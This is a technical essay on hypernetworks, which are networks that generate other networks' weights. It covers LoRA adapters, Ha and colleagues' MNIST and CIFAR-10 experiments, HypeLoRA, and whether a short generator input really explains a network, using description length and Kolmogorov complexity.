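# Hypernetworks: networks that generate neural network weights, and where their opacity goes

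## What a hypernetwork is and what it would mean to explain its output

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network, called the target network. Weights are the adjustable numbers in a network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Ordinary training sets a network's weights directly, through many small corrections that lower its error on examples. With a hypernetwork, training corrects the hypernetwork instead, and the target network uses the weights it produces to do a task such as recognising images or continuing a text. "Generator" is a broader term for any network that outputs weights, however it was trained.

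The generator's input, called the conditioning input, can be very short. It may be a few learned numbers, a sentence about a task, a document, an image or random noise. *vSFT* (2026), a proposal for software agents that update their weights in response to verbal feedback, presents this as an advantage because people can store and edit a model's adapter (a small add-on to its weights) as ordinary text and generate the weights only when they need them.

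Trained networks are opaque in the sense that nobody can give a usable account of how they get from input to output, even though anyone with the file can read every weight. If a hypernetwork can generate a working network from one sentence, that sentence may supply some of the missing account, or the part nobody understands may now be in the hypernetwork.

### How the task loss trains the generator

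Write z for the conditioning input, φ for the generator's own weights, θ for the weights it produces, x for an input to the task and y for the answer. Then

θ = g_φ(z)

y = f_θ(x)

where g is the generator and f the target network. A loss L measures how far y is from the correct answer. Ordinary training computes ∂L/∂θ, the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Here θ cannot move by itself, because it is whatever g computes. So the calculation goes one stage further back, by the chain rule:

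∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂φ)

The first factor comes from the target network and the task. The second measures how the generated weights change when the generator changes. In *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning*, Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat φ as the only learnable weights. If z is a learned vector, the same rule gives ∂L/∂z, and training adjusts z as well.

A simple example is a target network with one weight, y = θx, whose generator is θ = az + b. With a = 1, b = 0 and z = 1, the generator outputs θ = 1, so for x = 2 the target network outputs 2. If the correct output is 6 and the loss is L = ½(y − 6)², then the loss is 8 and ∂L/∂θ is −8. Since z = 1, the derivatives with respect to a and b are also −8. A step of size 0.05 raises a to 1.4 and b to 0.4, which raises θ to 1.8 and y to 3.6, and reduces the loss to 2.88. The same step also changes the networks generated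 for other values of z. For z = 2, θ rises from 2 to 3.2. Sharing a and b in this way can help when tasks are related and data are scarce, but it also means that no generated network has a training history of its own.

Chauhan and colleagues advise against using a hypernetwork where a standard network will do. Designers have to initialise a hypernetwork so that the weights it generates start in a sensible range, which standard initialisation methods do not guarantee. Hypernetworks can also be very large, because a final layer that connects 1,000 units to a million outputs has a billion weights. Designers therefore often have the hypernetwork generate the target network's weights in pieces, and use an embedding to specify which piece to generate. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as the third layer of a network, and is adjusted during training.

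### Frozen base models and LoRA adapters

Another way to shrink the output is to generate only a change to a network that already works. The large pretrained network is the base model, and its own weights stay frozen, meaning that training leaves them as they are. The usual form for the change is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper way to adapt language models. For a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer computes

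h = W₀x + BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. The product BA is as large as W₀, but only B and A need storing.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 by 4,096 as a typical matrix size and 8 as a typical rank. At those sizes, the two factors hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In ordinary LoRA training, B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, an engineer can add BA into W₀, so that the adapter takes no extra time in use, and can later subtract it to make room for another adapter.

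A hypernetwork can replace that training by generating A and B. But the adapter does nothing without the base model, so any account of how the adapted network computes its answers also has to cover the billions of frozen weights.

### Training on the task, or on saved weights

The chain-rule scheme above is end-to-end training, in which the generator is trained without example weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with methods that treat trained networks as data. In these methods, researchers collect checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and train a generator to model them. The simplest case is reconstruction training, in which the generator learns to reproduce each checkpoint θ* from a compressed code z, and the loss is a distance such as ‖g_φ(z) − θ*‖².

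That distance is an awkward measure of success, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network does. A layer of ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A generator that reproduced the saved network with its neurons in a different order would incur a large loss, even though the two networks behave identically. Some researchers therefore add a loss term that compares the two networks' outputs, as Han and colleagues report. End-to-end training avoids the problem because its loss depends only on the target network's outputs, but it needs task data and a pass through the target network at every step.

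"Reconstruction" also has another meaning in this literature. *SHINE* (2026) presents a hypernetwork that turns a text into a LoRA adapter, and part of its pretraining is called reconstruction. The language model, with the adapter attached, receives only a command to reproduce the text, and the loss measures how well it does so. This training uses no saved weights as targets, and it is end-to-end because the gradient runs through the language model into the hypernetwork.

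### One network, one per task, one per input

Some hypernetworks generate only one network. In *HypeLoRA* (2026), each layer of the language model RoBERTa has an embedding of 128 unlabeled numbers learned in training. The generator uses this embedding to compute the layer's LoRA factors, each of which has 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers. The embeddings are fixed after training, so an engineer could compute the adapter once, save it and delete the generator.

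Other hypernetworks build a new network for each task. Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system used as a baseline in *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), generates both factors of every adapted matrix. Its input is a vector representing the task, joined to embeddings for the layer, the type of matrix and the factor wanted. The conditioning input can begin as a human-written sentence that other people can read.

A hypernetwork can also generate new weights for every input, or even for every step within one input, so that the weights depend partly on the data being processed. Less often, the hypernetwork itself takes noise as input. Chauhan and colleagues describe hypernetworks that turn random numbers into many versions of a network, and the disagreement among these versions gives a measure of uncertainty.

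### Fast weights, HyperNEAT and the name

The idea of changing a network's weights at every time step predates the word "hypernetwork". In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) used a slow network, whose weights changed only through training, to alter the weights of a fast network at every time step. A journal paper, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, followed in 1992. In one experiment, the fast network had one input, representing the question of where a driver had parked his car, and three outputs, one for each parking slot. A detector fired briefly when he parked, amid random distracting signals, and the slow network had to set the three connecting weights so that the fast network could still output the correct slot later. It learned this within 6,000 time steps. A person can read the generated network because the strong connection marks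 the slot.

Schmidhuber had already faced the size problem too. Giving the slow network one output for each fast weight takes a lot of computation when the fast network is large, so he also tried one output for each unit of the fast network. He then set each weight change to the product of the outputs for the two units that the weight connects. For a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the slow network needs 2,000 outputs instead of a million. The resulting matrix of weight changes is a column vector times a row vector, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

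HyperNEAT, described in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009), instead uses artificial evolution to find a small pattern-producing network that takes the coordinates of a connection and returns its weight. Because the weights depend on coordinates, the small network can easily produce symmetries and repeated motifs, and it can fill in a larger target network without further evolution. The networks generated for a visual task had over eight million connections.

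In *Hypernetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) credited both predecessors, coined the name and trained the hypernetwork and main network together by gradient descent, starting with image classifiers and recurrent networks. They compared the hypernetwork to a genotype, an organism's inherited instructions, and the main network to a phenotype, the organism that results. The genotype in this comparison is the hypernetwork itself, not its short input vector.

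### Three senses of "explain"

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, but nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog. Similarly, a genome is far more compact than a body, and knowing the genome is not the same as knowing how the body works.

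In the weakest sense, then, a short input explains a network if it describes the network well enough for someone with the right decoder to rebuild the weights. The description is longer if it has to include the decoder. Lillicrap and Kording think that compactness has so far been necessary for understanding. They do not think it is sufficient, because researchers have compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters without making them more readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tie explanation to compression, but point out that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the file it compresses.

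Someone else may only want to know what the network will do. A task description such as "solve school arithmetic problems" helps if it lets people predict the adapted model's behaviour on new inputs better than they could without it. They may rely on the description only because earlier descriptions led to adapters that behaved as described. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken a model accepted on this basis to an oracle, which gives predictions without reasons.

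Naming the mechanism is more demanding. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain trained networks by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Matching the final outputs is not enough, because a different procedure could produce the same ones. A mechanistic explanation can still be long. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), classes the complete list of a network's operations and weights as a causal and mechanistic explanation that fails on simplicity because it compresses nothing.

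We don't know whether a better account exists for most networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful. They argue that much of what a capable network stores is plain facts about the world (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children hold them), which no summary can shorten.

The 7 on a washing machine's dial is a very short description of an hour's washing, but a newcomer can't use it to predict anything. The words beside it, "wool, cold, gentle spin", let the owner predict what will happen to a jumper, though he may not know how the machine controls its drum. The circuit diagram in the service manual shows that mechanism, but it runs to several pages, and few owners could tell from it whether the jumper will shrink.

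## Generating a fixed network from layer embeddings

For their image classifiers, Ha and colleagues built a generator simple enough that a reader can write it out in full and count its parameters. It turns each layer's embedding into that layer's weights. These weights stay the same for every image, unlike those in the paper's recurrent networks, which change at every time step.

The target network is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter is applied to one input channel, such as the red part of a photograph or one output of an earlier layer, and contributes to one output channel. A layer with 16 input channels and 16 output channels therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 filters. If each filter measures 7 by 7, the layer has 12,544 weights, which together form its kernel.

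### From embedding to kernel

The generator builds a kernel in slices. A slice contains all the filters that read from one input channel, so a layer with 16 input channels has 16 slices. Starting from the embedding z, the generator computes for slice i

a_i = W_i z + B_i

where W_i is a small matrix and B_i a short list of offsets. Every slice has its own W_i and B_i. The result a_i is a list of d numbers, and Ha and colleagues make d equal to the length of z. A second step turns this list into weights:

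K_i = B_out + a_i1 T_1 + a_i2 T_2 + … + a_id T_d

Each T is a template, an array the same size as the slice, and B_out is another array of that size. The list a_i gives the amount of each template in slice i. Ha and colleagues stack the templates into a single array, the output tensor W_out, which all slices share. The slices are placed side by side to form the kernel.

A deeper network uses the same generator for all its layers, and only the embedding differs from one layer to the next. This works as long as the kernels are the same size. Kernel sizes vary in the deep classifiers of the second experiment, but the numbers of channels are always multiples of 16. The generator therefore makes tiles with 16 input and 16 output channels, which are combined to form each layer's kernel. A layer with 32 input and 64 output channels takes 2 × 4 = 8 tiles, each with its own embedding.

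Ha and colleagues acknowledge that two linear steps in a row can do nothing that a single linear step can't. They keep both so that the generator can store the large templates once and vary only the small W_i and B_i between slices. A generator that went straight from z to the weights would need a separate set of templates for every slice.

### Four numbers for 12,544 weights

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The target was a small two-layer convolutional network, and the generator produced the second kernel, which has the 7×7×16×16 shape described above. The embedding had four numbers. For D layers with filters of width f, N_in input channels, N_out output channels and embeddings of length N_z, the number of learned parameters is

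N_z·D + d·(N_z + 1)·N_in + f²·N_out·(d + 1)

The first term counts the embeddings, the second counts the W_i and B_i, and the third counts the templates and B_out. With one layer, N_z = d = 4, f = 7 and 16 channels on each side, this comes to

4 + 320 + 3,920 = 4,244

The generator has 4,240 parameters, not counting the four numbers of the embedding. Nearly all of them are in the four templates and B_out, which have 7 × 7 × 16 = 784 each. Even without offsets, a one-step generator would need 4 × 12,544 = 50,176 parameters, four times as many as the kernel it generates.

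The network with the generated kernel classified 99.24 per cent of the 10,000 test digits correctly, against 99.28 per cent for an ordinary network, a difference of four images.

### A point on a learned plane

Putting the first formula into the second and collecting the terms gives, for the whole kernel,

K = P_0 + z_1 P_1 + z_2 P_2 + z_3 P_3 + z_4 P_4

Each P is an array the same size as the kernel and does not depend on z. A function that adds fixed multiples of its inputs to a constant is called affine. If z had only two numbers, the possible kernels would form a flat sheet, with P_0 as a point on it and P_1 and P_2 as directions along it. Because z has four numbers, they form a four-dimensional plane in a space of 12,544 dimensions, one for each weight.

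The plane determines which kernels the generator can make, and z specifies one of them. Even z = 0 gives a complete kernel, P_0. Most of what the network has learned about digits may therefore be in the plane.

In the MNIST experiment, the embedding z is not needed after training. The generator makes only one kernel, so an engineer can compute the 16 lists a_i, save them, and discard z and every W_i and B_i. The engineer can then rebuild the same kernel from 3,984 numbers: 64 in the lists and 3,920 in the templates and B_out. The individual coordinates of z also have no fixed meaning. Doubling the first number in z and halving the first column of every W_i leaves the kernel unchanged, so someone who reads the four numbers in z without the generator learns nothing about the filters.

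A plane that training can't move needs many more dimensions. Li and colleagues, in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), placed a random plane in a network's weight space, trained only the coordinates on that plane, and found the smallest number of dimensions that gave about 90 per cent of normal performance. LeNet, a small convolutional network, needed about 275 dimensions on MNIST, where it had 44,426 weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it had 62,006 weights and needed 2,900 dimensions. The comparison with four dimensions is loose, since the networks differ and the MNIST generator supplies only one layer, but much of the gap arises because training can't move the random plane.

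In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest dimension at which a random plane is certain to meet the set. For a flat set, they prove that this equals the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. A random four-dimensional plane among 12,544 weights would therefore be certain to meet a flat set of good kernels only if that set had at least 12,540 dimensions. A learned plane doesn't need the set to be that large, because training can shift and tilt the plane until it passes through a good kernel. Training could do the same with a zero-dimensional plane, which is a single point. The figure of 275 is therefore evidence of how hard MNIST is for LeNet, whereas the four in the hypernetwork experiment is only a setting that Ha and colleagues chose.

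### Thirty-six layers from one generator

The plane matters more when the generator has to make many kernels. In their second experiment, Ha and colleagues used two versions of a 40-layer wide residual network to classify images from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Version 40-2 has twice as many channels as version 40-1. For each network, one generator produced the kernels for 36 layers. It computed each tile of 3-by-3 filters, which had 2,304 weights, from an embedding of 64 numbers.

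| Network | Error, ordinary | Parameters, ordinary | Error, generated | Parameters, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-1 | 6.73% | 0.563 million | 8.02% | 0.097 million |
| 40-2 | 5.66% | 2.236 million | 7.23% | 0.148 million |

The wider network shrinks to a fifteenth of its size and makes 157 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The narrower one shrinks to about a sixth and makes 129 more. The generated versions also had a longer training schedule, at least 672,000 steps against 140,000, so stopping too early is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes.

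It is harder to say whether generating the weights saved parameters better than using a smaller ordinary network would have. The smallest ordinary network whose size Ha and colleagues list, 40-1, has nearly four times as many parameters as the generated 40-2 and a slightly lower error.

A wide layer needs many embeddings, one for each tile, rather than a single "layer embedding". In 40-2, the 36 generated layers take 966 tiles, whose embeddings total 61,824 numbers, almost as many as the generator's 75,920. The narrower 40-1 has a generator of the same size but only 242 tiles, whose embeddings total 15,488 numbers. The remaining parameters in each network, such as those in the first layer, are trained in the usual way.

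Ha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the sharing. They argue that layers at different depths extract different levels of features and work best with different kinds of filters, whereas the generator makes all the layers share some structure. The 64 degrees of freedom they ascribe to each layer strictly belong to each tile, so a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, which has 64 tiles, has 4,096 coordinates. But every tile in every generated layer has to lie on the same 64-dimensional plane in a 2,304-dimensional space.

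Sharing may not fully explain the lost accuracy. Babu, Savarese and Maire, in *HyperNetwork Designs for Improved Classification and Robust Meta-Learning*, trace the weak results of hypernetworks to problems in training them, including gradients of the wrong scale and a lack of effective regularisation (measures that keep a network from overfitting). They report that hypernetwork versions of standard residual networks generalise better than the originals once these problems are corrected. If they are right, better training might recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the plane.

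Sharing also reduces accuracy less when a network has more weights than it needs. In *Learning Implicitly Recurrent CNNs Through Parameter Sharing*, Savarese and Maire (2019) computed each layer's kernel as a weighted sum of learned templates, which they describe as a simple kind of hypernetwork. Their base model, a much larger wide residual network, had 36 million parameters and an error of 4.00 per cent on CIFAR-10. When each group of six layers shared a single template, the network had 12 million parameters and an error of 4.01 per cent, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19.25 to 19.73 per cent.

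### What the saving tells a reader about the filters

Many hypernetworks have a short input and a very large generator. Here the input and generator together are smaller than the weights they replace, so there is a saving even when the generator is counted. This shows that the classifier can work nearly as well with filters far less varied than two million independent weights would allow.

This gives someone inspecting the MNIST layer less to look at. The ordinary layer has 256 filters of 7 by 7. In the generated layer, the four templates and B_out contain 16 such filters each, which makes 80 filters and 64 mixing amounts to inspect. Ha and colleagues print some generated filters beside ordinary ones to show how similar they look, so the generated filters are about as readable as ordinary ones. The templates are not natural parts of the filters, because, like the coordinates of z, they can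 be blended with one another and the mixing amounts adjusted to match without changing the kernel. The network also still applies all 256 filters when it classifies a digit, so an account of how it reaches its answer has to cover all of them.

Ha, in his blog post *hyper networks* (2016), compares the short description to a program in a high-level language like Python that a computer translates into machine instructions. The generator does a similar translation, but an embedding is harder to read than Python, because Python's words mean the same thing in every program and the numbers in an embedding have meaning only in combination with the generator trained with them. Ha also suggests that most of the weights in very deep networks may not be useful in themselves, and that they act as placeholders which let a large number of neurons compute. That would explain why a network can keep most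 of its accuracy when its weights have so little freedom, but what those neurons compute would still need explaining.

In an experiment in the appendix to the hypernetwork paper, the generator's inputs are the positions of pixels and hidden units, which people can interpret, much as in HyperNEAT. The generator has only 801 parameters and produces a layer of 200,704 weights. Ha and colleagues found that the resulting filters resembled those of a convolutional network, although the target network was fully connected and nothing in its design favoured local patterns. With generated weights, the target network's best accuracy on MNIST was 93.5 per cent, against 98.5 per cent when it was trained normally. Ha attributes the gap to the smoothness that such generators impose, and writes in *hyper networks* that "A good looking weight matrix is not useful if it doesn't work." He and his colleagues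 turned to learned embeddings to improve accuracy, and so gave up inputs that a person could interpret.

Comparing learned coordinates across layers can still be informative, because layers with the same coordinates have the same weights, whatever the coordinates mean. Savarese and Maire looked for such matches in a network where each group of six layers shared four templates. In one group, the coordinates nearly repeated every two layers. When Savarese and Maire replaced those six layers with a loop of two, run three times, the error rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They also trained a related network from five random starting points. The details differed, but layers two steps apart tended to match each time.

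This repeated step is very hard to find in an ordinary network, where thousands of separate weights would have to line up by chance. It also seems to affect what the network can do. Marking the shortest path between two points on a grid is a task that suits a repeated procedure, and the network with shared templates learned it faster than an ordinary one and performed better as the distances grew. The coordinates identify the repeated step, but researchers have to study the templates to work out what it does to the image.

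### HypeLoRA: embeddings for adapters

Ten years after the original paper, *HypeLoRA* applies layer embeddings to LoRA adapters for RoBERTa. The adapters change the query and value attention matrices in each layer. Each adapter consists of two smaller matrices, A and B, which have separate embeddings. A layer therefore has four embeddings, and a 12-layer RoBERTa model with a width of 768 has 48. All 48 go through the same generator.

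One version of the generator is a plain four-layer network that processes the embeddings one at a time. The other is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that processes all the embeddings together. In the transformer version, changing one layer's embedding can alter the adapters of other layers, so an embedding no longer describes only its own layer.

In a second variant, the A factors are drawn at random once at the start and never trained, and the generator produces only B. Since A acts on the input before B does, B in a rank-8 adapter receives only eight fixed, random combinations of the input's values.

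Both designs were meant to make the model better calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated model, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A shared generator was expected to force the layers to adapt together and make the model less overconfident. The tests used CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and SST-2, where it judges whether a text is positive or negative. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. All figures are averages over three runs.

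| Adapter | CoLA score | CoLA calibration error | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.94 | 0.120 | 94.99% | 0.046 |
| Transformer, A and B generated | 64.42 | 0.119 | 94.78% | 0.040 |
| Transformer, random A | 60.69 | 0.100 | 94.56% | 0.028 |
| Plain network, A and B generated | 63.54 | 0.116 | 94.84% | 0.037 |
| Plain network, random A | 48.25 | 0.130 | 92.89% | 0.047 |

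The transformer's lead of 0.48 points on CoLA is much smaller than the 1.75-point spread between its runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Generating both factors did little for calibration on CoLA. The clearest gain came on SST-2, from the transformer with random A factors, but the same variant lost more than three points on CoLA. *HypeLoRA* attributes the gain to the reduced freedom of the adapter. However, the comparison does not include ordinary LoRA with random, frozen A factors, so it is unclear whether the generator contributed anything. With the plain network, random A factors made both accuracy and calibration worse, and the CoLA scores varied by 13 points between runs.

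*HypeLoRA* also claims that the shared generator drastically reduces the number of parameters, but its own layer sizes contradict this. The 48 generated factors contain 294,912 numbers in total. The plain network that generates them, with hidden layers of 2,048 units, has about 21 million weights, or 72 times as many. In the transformer version, the last layer alone has 1.6 million weights (256 × 6,144), five times the total count of numbers generated.

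The sizes may also explain why sharing had so little effect on calibration. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 966 tiles had to fit on a 64-dimensional plane, which forced them to have something in common. The last layer of the HypeLoRA transformer has 256 dimensions for only 48 factors, enough to store 48 completely unrelated ones.

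## How much of the description lies in the input and how much in the generator

Ha and colleagues used an input of four numbers for their MNIST layer, but anyone who wants to rebuild its 12,544 weights also needs the generator, which has 4,240 parameters. A description length has to count both:

L(weights) ≤ L(code) + L(generator) + c

L(weights) is the length in bits of the shortest description from which a computer could print the weights. One such description consists of the code, the generator, and a small fixed program of length c that runs the generator on the code. L(weights) is therefore at most the combined length of these three parts.

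At 32 bits per number, the code takes 128 bits and the generator takes 135,680, while a plain list of the weights takes 401,408. Together, the code and generator are therefore about a third as long as the list, and the code is less than 0.1% of their combined length.

When one generator makes several networks, its parameters count only once toward the total. HypeLoRA's plain generator is 72 times the size of its adapter, so it would have to make more than 70 adapters before it saved any parameters, and it makes only one.

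Compression contests count size in the same way. The Hutter Prize, which rewards the compression of a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text, counts the compressed file, the decompressor and any command-line options. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* also counts any dictionaries and configuration files that the decompressor needs. Otherwise, an entrant could put the whole text in the decompressor and submit an empty file. The essay *hutter prize* points out that memorising the text only moves it from the compressed file into the model, and the contest counts both.

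Conditional complexity is also a standard way to leave the generator out of the count. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the conditional complexity K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y, without counting the length of y. The claim that four numbers describe a kernel is conditional in this sense, with the generator as y.

### The invariance theorem

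A programming language is a decoder too, and the length of a program depends on the language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that prints x and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi give the invariance theorem as

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

for any two general-purpose languages, where C depends on the languages but not on x. The proof uses a compiler. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. A compiler in the other direction gives the other half of the bound.

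According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting reasonable choices of language to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If he was right, the choice hardly affects the comparison between 135,808 bits and 401,408, but a difference of hundreds of bits could easily exceed the 128 bits of the code.

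The theorem's bound is useful only if the languages are fixed before x is chosen, so the decoder can't be built around the weights in question. Suppose that an engineer looks at a finished set of weights and then invents a language in which the single symbol 0 prints them. The weights now have a one-symbol description and the theorem still holds, but the compiler for the new language has to contain the weights, so C is about as large as the description that the new language seemed to avoid. A different set of weights would need a different language with a different C.

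In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) considers the complaint that changing the encoding can make complex things simple and simple things complex. He answers that "we are not allowed to use just any code we like". In the basic setting of coding theory, sender and receiver agree on a code before they communicate.

A hypernetwork is also not a general-purpose language. The MNIST generator can produce only the kernels on its four-dimensional plane, so other kernels have no code. For a restricted decoder T, only half of the theorem holds, namely that K(x) is at most the length of x's code under T plus a constant b_T, which covers the description of T. If T is the generator, this bound is the same two-part count as before.

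It is fair to leave the generator out of the description if engineers train it on other tasks and freeze it before the new task arrives, because it then can't contain the answer to that task. A 20-bit code can select one of at most 2²⁰ networks, about a million, all fixed in advance. If one of these does well on the new task, and good networks for that task are rare, the new task probably has something in common with the old ones. Such a result is much better evidence of shared structure than a short code for a network that the generator was trained to produce.

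### A generator that needs no input

Consider a generator that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds an output bias:

g(z) = Az + b

If a generator Az + b has A set to zero and b set to a complete set of trained weights θ*, it outputs θ* for every z. The code z then takes zero bits, but the generator takes as many as the weights did, so nothing has been saved or explained. A random seed is also short and explains just as little, although a small program can use it to reproduce millions of starting weights exactly.

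Less extreme generators allow the same transfer. If the generator makes the weights Az* + b from a code z*, an engineer can replace the bias b with b + Az* and the code z* with zero, and the weights stay the same. The division between code and generator is therefore partly arbitrary when the generator makes only one network. When it makes several, the engineer can still set one code to zero this way, but the differences between the codes remain.

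Ha and colleagues' generator is more limited because all its slices share one set of templates and one output bias. With every W_i set to zero, it still produces a constant kernel, but each slice of that kernel must be a mixture of the shared templates plus the bias, so the generator could not store an arbitrary kernel.

### Relabelling the code

Doubling one number in the MNIST code and halving the matching column of every W_i, which leaves the kernel unchanged, is one case of a more general relabelling. The code z affects the weights only through the lists

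a_i = W_i z + B_i

Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace every code z by Mz and every W_i by W_i M⁻¹. Then

(W_i M⁻¹)(Mz) + B_i = W_i (M⁻¹M) z + B_i = W_i z + B_i

Every a_i is the same as before, and since the templates and the output bias haven't changed, every generated weight is the same too.

For example, if the code is (2, 5) and W has the single row (3, 1), their product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If M adds the second coordinate to the first, the code becomes (7, 5), the row becomes (3, −2), and the product is still 3 × 7 − 2 × 5 = 11. The first coordinate has risen from 2 to 7 without changing the network.

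Adding a fixed vector s to every code also leaves the generated weights unchanged if W_i s is subtracted from every B_i, so even the position of zero is arbitrary. The argument applies to any generator whose first step is a linear layer with freely trained weights, whatever the later layers do. It doesn't apply to a sentence that a person types in, because the meanings of its words don't depend on the generator.

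All these changes preserve the plane of kernels that the generator can produce. They also preserve some relations between codes. Equal codes stay equal, and a code halfway between two others stays halfway. This is why Savarese and Maire could find a repeated step by looking for layers with matching coordinates. But distances and angles between codes can change. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than (0, 2) is, but after an M that multiplies the first coordinate by ten, (0, 2) is closer. A plot of codes in which similar layers appear to cluster may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of M, whereas distances between the generated weights do not.

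How much we can learn from the codes depends on how many there are. The MNIST experiment has only one, and a suitable M turns any nonzero code into (1, 0, 0, 0). In 64 dimensions, a relabelling with a shift can move 65 codes to almost any 65 positions, which then determine the positions of all the others. The wider CIFAR-10 network has 966 codes, so the arrangement of the remaining 901 contains information about how the tiles are related. HypeLoRA has 48 codes in 128 dimensions, few enough for a relabelling to move all of them, so for almost any other arrangement of those codes there is a plain generator that makes exactly the same adapter.

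How the generator is trained can reduce this freedom. For instance, a penalty on the squares of the codes and of the W_i rules out most stretching but still permits rotations. Recovering a particular set of coordinates requires stronger conditions.

### Is opacity conserved?

Even when a short code contains very little, the total amount to explain can stay the same, grow or shrink. With the constant-output generator it stays the same, because whatever becomes easier to understand in the target network becomes harder in the generator. HypeLoRA's plain generator is much larger than its adapter, so anyone who wants to explain how the adapter arose has more to explain than before. Sharing can reduce the amount. Savarese and Maire found that six layers could become a loop of two, which left two sets of filters to explain instead of six.

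Apart from the constant, a code and its generator together need at least K(θ) bits, where K(θ) is the complexity of the weights θ they reproduce. But this bound depends on θ, and training through a generator usually finds different weights from ordinary training. The generated weights may have a much lower bound.

No one can calculate the floor in general, either. If a program could compute K, another short program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression programs such as gzip give upper estimates of K, but even when their output is long, a shorter description may exist.

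### Small target networks and large generators

Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, worked out when a hypernetwork makes the target network smaller and when it makes the whole system smaller. They consider a function y(x, I), where x is the ordinary input of m₁ numbers and I is the conditioning input of m₂ numbers. Each fixed I gives a function of x, which they treat as one task.

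A hypernetwork computes g(x; f(I)), where the generator f produces all the weights of the target network g. Galanti and Wolf compare it with what they call the embedding method, q(x, e(I)), in which a network e turns I into a vector and the main network q takes that vector and x as inputs. The weights of q are the same for every task.

Galanti and Wolf call a hypernetwork modular if g can be as small as the smallest network that could handle the hardest single task. A hypernetwork can be modular in this sense without having separate parts that a person could examine.

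The functions in the theorems are smooth, meaning that their derivatives up to order r exist and are bounded. The number of parameters needed depends on the permitted error ε. With r = 1, the function can't change faster than a certain rate, so knowing its value at points ε apart is roughly enough. Covering m dimensions takes about (1/ε)^m such points. The example in the table uses an error of 0.1, r = 1, m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 3, and ignores constant factors.

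| Result | What it covers | Growth in parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Any network family that can approximate every smooth function of x and I | At least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)/r) | 100,000 |
| Theorem 2 | Main network q, embedding of fixed length, r = 1 | At least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)) | 100,000 |
| Theorem 3 | Main network q, embedding of any length, r = 1 | At least ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)) | 10,000 |
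| Theorem 4 | Target network g of a hypernetwork | At most ε^(−m₁/r) | 100 |
| Theorem 5 | Whole hypernetwork, for specially structured functions | At most ε^(−m₂/r) + ε^(−m₁/r) | 1,100 |

The proofs assume that the activation function meets certain technical conditions and, in Theorems 2 and 3, that the networks don't react too sharply to small changes in their inputs. Galanti and Wolf also assume that each target has a unique best approximation within a family of networks, and that an extra neuron always improves an imperfect fit. To test uniqueness, they trained two small networks from different starting points to imitate the same larger one. The two small networks ended up much closer to each other than to the larger one.

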